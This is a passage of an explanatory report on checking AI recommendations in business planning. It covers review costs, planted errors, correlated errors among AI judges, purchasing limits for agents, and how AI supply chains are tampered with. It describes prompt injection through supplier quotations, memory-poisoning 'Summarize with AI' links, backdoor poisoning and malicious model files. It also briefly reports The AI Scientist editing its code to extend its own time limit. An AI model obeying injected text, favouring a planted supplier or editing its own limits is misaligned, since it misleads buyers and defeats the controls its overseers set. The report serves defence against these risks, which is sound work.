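Many people who use these tools would otherwise have no analyst to ask, or would have to wait days for one. In Virk and Liu's surveys, 18 of 26 professionals said they used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data at least weekly. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an older experiment in which people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with a natural-language tool, compared with 56 when they searched by selecting filters. In their own study, the tool they tested was less accurate but faster, so its users produced 4.6 correct answers an hour, compared with 4.2 for people who wrote their own queries. But they also produced more wrong answers an hour, which matters a lot if nobody can tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

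Microsoft's cloud supply chain is a good example of what such tools can do. *How Generative AI Improves Supply Chain Management* (Menache, Pathuri and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*) describes the work, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues give more technical detail. Microsoft has to decide which servers to send to which data centres, and when. An optimisation program makes the plan, and planners check that it meets the needs of the business. The planners are not necessarily experts in optimisation, so they used to send questions to the engineers and often waited days for a satisfactory answer.

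A planner can now ask how much more it would cost to install a group of servers a week earlier. The language model turns the question into a small change to the existing optimisation model, the solver calculates a new plan, and the language model explains the difference. The new plan is used only for comparison, so a wrong answer does not automatically move any servers. Microsoft estimates that the system saves planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating such decisions.

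A related tool compares successive versions of the plan for server demand. It reports who changed what and why, and points out possible errors. This analysis used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes. Planners can check the report against the two plans, which is easier than working out every change themselves.

These figures come from people at Microsoft who built or used the system and from an academic partner, and they do not include the number of wrong answers planners caught. Lee, Mellou and colleagues report in *Microsoft Transforms its Cloud Supply Chain with Optimization and Generative AI* that the wider planning service cut cycle times by more than half. That service also uses machine learning and conventional optimisation, so the language model may account for only part of the improvement.

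Language models can also find things that people had no time to look for. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe a car manufacturer with thousands of supplier contracts. Some promised discounts on large orders, but the purchasing staff had not been claiming them. A language model found the clauses, and the manufacturer saved millions of dollars. This use is safe because a buyer can read the clause before asking for the discount, and if the model misses one, the company loses no more than it already was.

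### Which safeguards help

Vendors warn users about some of these limits. In August 2025, Microsoft launched the COPILOT function in Excel, which puts a language model's answer into a spreadsheet cell. At launch, Microsoft told customers to use ordinary formulas for any task that needs accuracy or reproducibility, and advised against using the function for work with legal, regulatory or compliance implications. The advice is sensible, since a formula such as SUM gives the same total every time. But someone who receives the finished spreadsheet may never see the warning, and Virk and Liu's participants missed serious flaws even though every task carried a warning.

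Companies can reduce the number of choices a tool can get wrong by storing fixed business definitions in a semantic layer, which sits between the user's question and the database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) explains that this layer defines each measure once, records which business terms refer to which columns, and lists the permitted joins. If "order value" always runs the same tested calculation, an order with three deliveries cannot be counted three times. Writing the rules down for the model may help much less, since Claude Code got only 20.3% of questions right even when given the relevant rules. And if a company defines revenue incorrectly in the semantic layer, every report that uses the definition will repeat the mistake.

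A visible query is useful to analysts, but most planners may be better served by a plain list of steps, as long as it shows intermediate results. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, give the example of a chatbot that says 31.3% of users abandon an online shop between adding an item to the basket and starting the checkout. The steps show that 67.3% of all visitors added an item and 36% started the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all visitors. Among visitors who added an item, the share who left was 31.3 / 67.3, or about 47%. A manager who saw the 47% figure might well spend more on fixing the checkout page.

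In two online experiments with 90 people each, Law and colleagues found that participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these steps than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the steps than with program code or no explanation. This is encouraging because persuasive explanations often make people trust right and wrong answers alike. However, participants who rated an incorrect claim lower had not necessarily found the error. The lead author also works for the company Adaptive Machines, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

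For the tripled order, the most useful step to show would be a row count, such as "1 order became 3 rows after adding deliveries". A planner who has never seen SQL could see from this that something has changed. In practice the count would cover all the orders, with something like 3,400 orders becoming 5,100 rows, and she would have a reason to ask an analyst before using the total.

Software can flag some suspicious queries. *SQLens* (2025) describes checks for invalid joins and for queries that use more tables than they need. The second check could catch the tripled order if the planner had asked only about orders. It would not help if she had asked for the value of orders delivered in March, because that query needs both tables and could still count an order several times even if it joined them correctly. Karayannidis's approach aims to catch such errors by working out what one row represents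 at each stage and comparing that with what the designer intended, but somebody has to state the intention first.

Tested templates are safer still for questions that come up every week. An analyst writes and tests a query for "value of orders placed with [supplier] in [month]", and the language model only fills in the blanks. The model can still choose the wrong template or month, so the screen should display both. Templates also limit what people can ask. Microsoft accepted a similar limit when it started with the most common questions and told planners which types the system could answer. The tool should prompt the user to clarify ambiguous questions. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of "Can we utilize factory F better?", which could mean lower costs, higher output or steadier production.

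In planning, a company can keep an optimisation model that specialists have tested and let the language model change only small parts of it. The software can then check each new plan against a separate, fixed list of limits, such as 600 cases for the east warehouse. In the earlier example, it would reject the plan to send 1,000 cases, however cheap it looked. People who know the warehouse have to write the list and update it when a loading bay closes. If the same language model writes both the plan and the list, it may leave the same limit out of both.

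## Checks before a recommendation is acted on

An automatic limit can reject a delivery plan that exceeds a warehouse's capacity, but many bad recommendations stay within such limits. For example, an AI may recommend a delivery of 900 cases of lids that would fit in the warehouse when the company needs only 500. Somebody has to look for errors like this, and few companies have enough staff to examine every recommendation closely.

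### Which recommendations to review

On average, a review pays for itself if

cost of review < chance of an error × loss from the error × chance that the review catches it

For the distributor's average order, the right-hand side is 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.4 = $40. Individual orders can differ greatly from that average, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Order | Chance of a serious error | Loss | Chance of catching it | Value of a review |
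|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder of cups | 1% | $400 | 50% | $2 |
| Stock for a promotion | 10% | $5,000 | 40% | $200 |
| Custom-printed cups | 2% | $20,000 | 60% | $240 |

If a review costs $5 of a planner's time, the distributor should place the routine reorders without review and accept an occasional $400 loss. Orders for printed cups go wrong much less often than promotion orders, but they deserve about as much attention because nobody else will buy the surplus.

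Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good recommendations. If planners needlessly change 2% of correct orders and each change costs $500, the distributor loses about $10 per order reviewed, and the average benefit falls from $40 to $30. Such mistakes can be common. Participants in the used-car pricing experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

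A company has to check decisions it cannot undo before acting on them. If a supplier accepts cancellations for two days, a planner can review an order the next day and still avoid most of the loss, but nobody can recall an email sent to thousands of customers.

An average is also a poor guide to a loss that could ruin the company. Suppose a decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $2 million, and a review would catch half of such errors. The formula values the review at $100. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million should be willing to pay more than $100 for the review, and it probably has too few past cases to know whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. It is safer to require a named person to approve every irreversible decision above a certain value, however good the software's record. The company can also make some decisions easier to reverse, for example by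 placing a small first order or holding customer emails for an hour before sending them.

### How many cases to sample

Random samples are most useful for orders that nobody normally reviews, because the company has no other early way to learn how often they are wrong. Suppose a fraction p of recommendations is wrong and staff examine n of them, chosen at random. The chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that figure must be no more than 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

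n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to the next whole number.

| Error rate | Cases needed | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | $745 |
| 1% | 299 | $1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $14,975 |

If a small fraction p of orders contain errors, staff need to check roughly 3 / p random orders to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If a distributor's staff check 149 random orders and find no errors, the distributor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

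The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 40%, an error rate of 2% looks like 0.8%, so they need to review 373 cases. The distributor can reduce this problem by sampling orders from a few months ago, for which it already knows how much it sold. This is too late to stop those orders, but it gives a better estimate of the error rate.

When staff check a sample of the orders the software recommends, they need to draw it from the type of order the company wants to know about. If the software gets 20% of promotion orders wrong, a random sample of 14 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Measuring how common errors are takes a much larger sample. If staff check 1,000 orders and find 20 errors, the true rate could still easily be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

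### Planted errors

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, a company can put recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. A sample of real orders is harder to use for this measurement, because somebody first has to find the errors the reviewers missed.

If planners catch 8 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 61%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 31% to 50%. The distributor can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the software makes. If planners find 8 real errors in a week and usually catch 40%, the software probably made about 20.

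Planting errors in recommended orders is a fair test of planners only if the errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious error, such as an order for 90,000 cases of cups, would make the planners look better than they are. Past mistakes, such as an order based on sales that somebody entered twice, are a good source if the product and dates are changed. Planners will approve some of the planted orders, so the software must stop those from reaching a supplier.

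Planting errors takes staff time and may cause resentment, especially if managers do it secretly or use the results to punish people. There is little direct evidence that planting errors improves the checking of business recommendations, but experiments with deliberately wrong advice show the value of measuring how many errors people catch.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes an experiment in which an AI judged from photographs and specifications whether a used car's price was reasonable. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was wrong on a quarter of them. Half of the 240 participants saw only its overall verdict. The others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

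| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |

People who saw the separate verdicts followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because it was usually right, their overall accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that looked only at overall accuracy might have adopted the new screen without noticing that its staff were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

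The change came from cases where the two separate verdicts agreed, in which the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Agreement was no reason to trust the AI, because the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. All the verdicts also came from the same model, GPT-5.1.

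In a real system, disagreement may well be a sign of error. The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree and telling users what the disagreement means. The researchers have not tested this, but a company could plant errors to find out whether it helps.

### Writing down an estimate first

A planner who writes down her own estimate before seeing the software's can compare the two. If she expects to need 500 cases and the software recommends 900, the difference gives her a reason to look for an error, such as double-counted sales. The company can require an explanation whenever the two figures differ by more than, say, 30%.

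This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but took more effort. At two minutes an order, estimates for all 1,000 of the distributor's weekly orders would take about 33 hours, while estimates for 100 promotion orders would take a little over three.

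Making a first estimate doesn't prevent people from moving too far towards the AI's figure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes an online forecasting experiment with 69 people. When participants received advice from two AI sources, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. A planner who did the same with an estimate of 500 cases and two AI recommendations of 900 each would order about 767. She would do better to treat her estimate as a reason to investigate than to average it with the AI recommendations.

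### Models that decline to answer

Some models can withhold an answer when their advice is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose the distributor's software withholds the recommended quantity for the 100 orders where its confidence is lowest, and those orders would have included 12 of the week's 20 errors. The error rate among the other 900 orders falls from 2% to about 0.9%. Planners have to work out the 100 orders themselves, which takes nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. If the software's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the planners do the same extra work but the error rate stays at 2%.

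Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions. For each decision, they chose an option, saw a message from the AI and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group learned at the start that the AI would advise only when it judged its input helpful, and on two of the middle tasks they saw only the message "No advice available." The researchers measured how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two tasks.

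| | Always advised | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant. Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When the AI always advised, their acceptance rate after a poor initial choice fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later. With abstention, it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

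Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. On two tasks where the abstention group got no advice, the other group's AI recommended an alternative even if the person had already made a good choice. When the researchers checked, they found no sign that this extra disagreement had discouraged the experts.

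The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice and abstained at random. The results are therefore evidence that abstention can keep confident people listening to the AI, but they don't show whether it helps anyone catch errors. A buyer who knows that the software declines difficult orders might reasonably assume that the rest are safe, and so be less likely to notice the 8 errors that remain.

### A second checker

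A second checker helps most when the two checkers miss different errors. Suppose each misses a fraction m of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. This is 0 if one checker's misses give no clue to the other's and 1 if both always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two checks each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, more than twice as many.

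Requiring a second person to approve an order helps less when both people tend to miss the same errors. If two planners each catch 40% of errors independently, together they catch 64%. If their detection of errors has a correlation of 0.5, they catch only 52%, so the second planner adds half as much. A second approver may also rely on the first, so the company could hide the first decision until the second person has decided. It could also choose someone with different information, such as a warehouse manager who knows that the last delivery of the same item is still unopened.

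Both people also need to be able to judge what they are approving. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that uses AI agents that approval prompts and pause buttons can give only the appearance of supervision. They did not test second approval, but their concern applies to a manager who sees only an order total and an "Approve" button. That manager would also need the stock count, past sales, and the time and authority to say no.

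### Using one AI to check another

According to ITPro, 36% of the UK business leaders in GWI's survey cross-check AI outputs with a different AI tool, while 31% check outputs only occasionally. Cross-checking with a different tool is less useful the more often different models make the same mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on one set of questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model alone. On a second set of questions, the models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right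 only 68% of the time.

The researchers also convert the correlation ρ between n judges' votes into an equivalent number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For a panel of ten smaller judges with a correlation of about 0.21, this comes to about 3.5. The figure measures how much separate information the votes contain, but doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies makes their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found little difference in error correlation between advanced models from the same company (0.40) and from different companies (0.42). The correlation between an advanced model and a small open-weight one was 0.07.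 However, adding small models to a panel did not always help, because they made many more errors. A mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time on the first set of questions, slightly less often than the three advanced models.

Other tests found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. Even using a different kind of AI may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated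 nearly all the confident errors of a separate type of model built for making judgements.

None of these tests involved purchase orders, so a company cannot assume that its own tools would show a correlation of 0.56. It can run both models on the same planted errors and count how many they both miss.

An AI checker can still be worth its cost. If one checker misses 30% of the distributor's 20 weekly errors, 6 get through. Adding a second checker whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's reduces this to 3.9, which saves about $10,500 a week. An automated check may cost only a few cents per order, although staff also have to deal with its false alarms. The same calculation would not justify replacing the planner if she is the only one who checks the shelves. Two models that read the same duplicated sales record may both approve an order for 900 cases. A few lines of ordinary code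 would stop the order by comparing it with the highest past sales, 550 cases.

People may also read too much into agreement between AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments with 348 people, 260 of whom took part in a comparison of one, three and five AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters would want to meet again. They answered, saw the advice and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

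In two of the three tasks, people made better decisions with three AI advisers than with one. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers brought no significant improvement over one in any task. Unanimous advice had a strong effect. In the income task with three advisers, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when only two were wrong.

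A dissenting adviser also made people less likely to accept good advice. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the correct one 90% of the time when all the advisers gave it, but only 46% of the time when one adviser disagreed. Tsuchiya and Baba chose advisers whose predictions varied, so unanimous advice was usually good. Unanimous advice from language models deserves less trust if the models tend to make the same errors. A company that shows planners several AI opinions should therefore show any dissent clearly and avoid presenting three similar models as three independent experts.

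### Limits on price, quantity and speed

Reviewers may not get a chance to stop an AI system that acts directly on prices or messages. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* repeats an example that an executive at an employee-monitoring software vendor gave to Bloomberg. A marketing employee at a US consumer electronics company used AI to set and post prices. Because of a mistake in the prompt, a flagship device appeared at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. The customer-service team spent weeks dealing with the consequences.

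In the second case, an employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails. The AI's instructions contained an error, and in less than six hours it sent over 18,000 people false notices of refunds or cancelled orders. This led to thousands of service requests. The accounts name neither company, so outsiders cannot easily check them, and the executive's employer sells software for monitoring staff. Even so, both mistakes are plausible and would have been fairly easy to limit.

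A rule that held every discount above 30% for approval would have stopped the first one. If the device normally cost $1,000, honouring 700 orders at $150 each would have brought in $595,000 less than the list price. The rule would not stop a mistaken 25% discount, so the company would still need to review smaller changes.

The email system needs a limit on how many messages it can send, or how fast. It sent 18,000 in under six hours, an average of at least 50 a minute, so a pause after the first 200 would have stopped it within about four minutes. A real campaign may need to reach 18,000 people, so somebody could read a random sample of the drafts before releasing the rest. That person should also check who is on the list, because even a well-written cancellation message is wrong if the customer's order is going ahead.

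Companies can use past orders to set such limits. If the distributor has never needed more than 550 cases of cups, it might hold any order above 600. It should also limit the total for each product and supplier over a week, because two orders of 450 would each pass the first limit. If the limits are too tight, they will stop many good orders, and staff may start approving the held ones without reading them. With 1,000 orders a week, planners would have ten to examine if the limits stopped 1% of them and 200 if they stopped 20%.

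### Why agents need limits before they act

An agent that can send orders, change prices and email customers needs limits before it starts, because a later review may find an error only after the money is gone. Passi and Singh distinguish between setting an agent's task and permissions in advance, watching it while it works, and examining its actions afterwards. Agents need all three because they decide how to reach a goal and may change their plan along the way. For example, a manager who approves the goal "clear the surplus cups" has not necessarily agreed to an 85% discount.

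Purchasing limits should be enforced by separate software that the agent has no permission to change, not only written into the agent's instructions. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments took longer than the time allowed, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A purchasing agent might be able to draft an order of any size, while the purchasing system blocks any order above 600 cases until a person approves it.

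Staff still need to review an agent's decisions afterwards because it can make many mistakes within its limits. For example, it might order 590 cases every week when the company sells 500. Staff can find this by comparing a random sample of its orders with later sales, then lower the limit or correct the forecast. They need a record of what the agent did and which data it used, since the final order may not show what caused the error.

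Fixed limits are also weak protection against somebody who knows them. An attacker who altered the model to favour one supplier could have it raise each order of 500 cases to 550, which is still below the limit of 600. Each order would probably look reasonable to a planner too, so the company would need to monitor the totals continuously to notice the change.

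## How models, data and AI software are tampered with

An attacker who wants software to place many slightly larger orders with one supplier has to change the model or something it depends on. Some of these changes require access to a developer's systems, but others need only an email address.

In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on these risks with security agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. It covers AI in general and refers readers to more specific advice for language models and agents. Outsiders can also mislead these systems through saved memory and incoming messages.

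### Where somebody can change an AI system

| What they change | Access they need | Effect | What a planner would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company's records, or a public source that a developer collects | The next model trained on the data learns a false pattern | Errors that look ordinary |
| Weights | The developer's systems or the stored model | The model gives different answers to the same questions | Believable but different recommendations |
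| Other parts of a model download | The page that offers the model, or a convincing copy of it | A harmful program runs, or extra instructions accompany every request | Often nothing, sometimes odd answers |
| Software packages | An account that can publish updates | The attacker's code runs on the company's computers | Usually nothing |
| Reference documents | Permission to edit a shared folder or a web page the model searches | The model relies on false facts | A wrong answer with a genuine-looking source |
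| Saved memory | One user who clicks a link or opens a document | An assistant applies the attacker's instruction in later conversations | The same company keeps coming first |
| Messages | An email address or a supplier account | The model obeys text that it should only have read | A changed ranking, or an action nobody requested |

Anyone who controls the servers or the company's account with an AI provider may be able to make several of these changes at once. The Australian guidance also warns that a provider can pass on problems from its own suppliers or from other customers who share its systems.

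Insiders often already have the access they need to tamper with a system. Suppose the distributor's software scores suppliers out of 100, with 60% of the score for price and 40% for punctuality. Supplier A gets 70 for price and delivers on time 95% of the time, so its total is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 95 = 80. Supplier B gets 75 for price but is on time only 82% of the time, so its total is 77.8. If an employee changes B's punctuality record to 96%, its total rises to 83.4 and the software ranks it first. A planner who checks the calculation will find no error, because the model has correctly scored a false record.

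A supplier can also mislead the software without tampering with it. If supplier B promises delivery in three days knowing it needs ten, it has lied to the distributor, but the software has correctly read what B wrote. If B's quotation also contains hidden text meant to make a language model rank B first, that is prompt injection. The false promise would have fooled a human buyer too, and the distributor can check for it by comparing B's promises with its past deliveries. The hidden text works only on a model, so the distributor would need a different remedy for it.

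### Broad damage, targeted changes and backdoors

The Australian guidance lists three kinds of malicious change to a model. Availability poisoning lowers its overall performance. Targeted poisoning adds a bias or lowers its performance on particular categories. Backdoor poisoning lets the model perform normally until a trigger appears.

Suppose the distributor's recommended orders are typically 15% above or below what it needs. If an attacker doubled that error to 30%, staff would probably notice the empty shelves and surplus stock within weeks, even if they blamed the weather rather than tampering.

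A targeted change can cost a lot while barely affecting average accuracy. Suppose 50 of the distributor's 1,000 weekly orders go to one supplier, at about $4,000 each, and an attacker makes the model add 10% of the quantity needed to each. The supplier sells an extra $20,000 of goods a week, or about $1 million a year. The average error across all 1,000 orders rises by at most half a percentage point, from 15% to 15.5%, which could easily be normal variation. The change is much easier to see in that supplier's orders alone.

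A model with a backdoor may give normal results even on the supplier's past orders. If the trigger occurs in one order in 10,000, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen orders has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary business, testing ordinary orders will not reveal the backdoor, however many are tested.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar distinction in *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy report on threats to US government AI. They call general damage sabotage and consider it fairly easy to detect by monitoring performance. They class hidden biases and backdoors as subversion. They are least worried about systematic political bias, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. This is less reassuring for a distributor, since a standard evaluation is unlikely to test whether a model favours one maker of paper cups.

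### A poisoned software package

LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that passes requests from a company's software to models from different developers. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first attack, in March, seems to have begun when the company scanned its own code with Trivy, a security tool that attackers had compromised. The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. These versions searched computers for passwords and access keys and sent what they found to the attackers.

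PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but it also warned everyone who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours. PyPI's estimate of the duration is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and gives the times of the first report and the block.

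The number of affected companies was presumably much smaller than 119,000, since one company's automated systems can download a package many times a day. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were set to install the newest version each time. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image, which fixed the version of each component, were not affected by the March attack.

LiteLLM then built a new release system with stronger safeguards, but attackers used that system in a second attack in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this attack to a master key that somebody put in a public code repository in May. The exposed key led to the theft of login tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. A day before this analysis appeared, LiteLLM still suspected a recently patched flaw in its software, so early explanations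 of an incident can be wrong even when they come from the victim.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete records of what had happened. Requiring a second account's approval did not prevent the attack, because the attacker controlled both accounts. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a valid signature did not prove that the release was safe.

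The new version again stole credentials, and its code ran whenever Python started on an affected computer, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Removing or updating the package could not undo the theft. A planner would probably not have noticed, because her forecasts and draft orders would have arrived as usual.

The documented harm in both attacks is stolen credentials, not altered recommendations. According to Help Net Security, the security firm Hudson Rock examined 153 gigabytes of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. A company's presence in the stolen data doesn't show that anyone used its information. Stolen credentials could still let an attacker run up a company's AI bills or log in and change its records. An attacker who controlled the gateway could also alter a recommendation before it reached the planner.

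### Malicious model files

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually receives other files along with the weights. These may include settings, programs that load the model, and a template that the software applies to every request. Attackers can hide malicious code in any of these files without changing the weights.

In May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's model for removing private information from text. The copy was on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run an extra file. On Windows computers, that file downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and other credentials.

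The fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated both figures. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. The download count is therefore a poor estimate of the number of victims, and the model's popularity was not a good reason to trust it. Hugging Face has since removed the model.

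ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, and an altered template made these two models include a harmful command in their replies. The other three contained instructions intended to make coding agents download and run a harmful script.

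Not every one of the 2,428 downloads caused an infection, because the attackers added the altered template to the first two models only on 26 November, a day before malspark published its findings. Earlier copies contained the harmful program but not the instruction that led to its use. These cases should concern companies that test only the weights, because a template could presumably also bias a supplier ranking.

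In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but looked more like proofs of concept than attacks. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of hearing about them, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*.

An attacker could reach many more companies by changing a genuine model on a site such as Hugging Face. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models or datasets, but the company was still investigating at the time.

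### Companies that plant recommendations in AI memory

Ordinary businesses as well as criminals have tried to change what an AI recommends. Many AI assistants can save facts and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to exploit this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company favourably.

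Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health, legal services and software, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers promote as a way to get AI to cite websites more often.

Suppose a planner at the distributor clicks such a button on a packaging company's blog. Weeks later, she asks her assistant which cup suppliers to consider, and it lists that company first. A colleague who asks the same question from his own account may get a different answer, because the instruction is in her saved memory, not in the model. The distributor's tests of the model would miss the instruction unless they ran from her account. She could find it herself, since most assistants let users view and delete saved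 memories, but she would first have to suspect something.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells some of the security software it recommends for finding these links. Even so, the 50 requests are good evidence that businesses are willing to manipulate AI recommendations, and a supplier may see this as marketing rather than an attack.

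Hidden instructions can also reach an assistant's memory through a document, email or web page, though the cases Microsoft counted used links. An instruction in a supplier's quotation may affect only the ranking a planner is preparing. If the assistant saves the instruction to memory, it can affect other purchases long after the planner has deleted the quotation.

### Poisoned training data

It is harder to find a documented case in which poisoned training data led a business to make a bad decision. The Australian guidance says that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it doesn't name the organisations or describe what happened to them.

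Banerjee and Aarne describe a public example from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it in training. Users could then get around some of the model's safety rules. The tampering happened outside a laboratory, but the researcher did it to show that it was possible, and it did not alter any company's recommendations.

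An attacker may need very little poisoned data to compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, even though the larger models learned from more text.

Banerjee and Aarne take this as a sign that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They may be right, but the largest commercial models are probably much bigger than 13 billion parameters, and their developers filter data and train the models further before release. In the study's main experiments, the backdoor made models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that 250 documents could make a model quietly favour one supplier.

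A company that trains a forecasting model on its own sales faces a more ordinary risk, which is that someone changes the sales records. Suppose the model forecasts next week's sales from the average of the last ten weeks, and somebody adds 10% to the sales recorded for one product in each of those weeks. The forecast for that product rises by 10%. A clerk who enters some sales twice could have the same effect by accident. The Australian guidance treats poor-quality data separately from poisoning because it is not an intentional attack, but it may be impossible to tell from the sales figures whether a change was intentional. The company would need to know who changed the records and when.

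### When the provider changes the model

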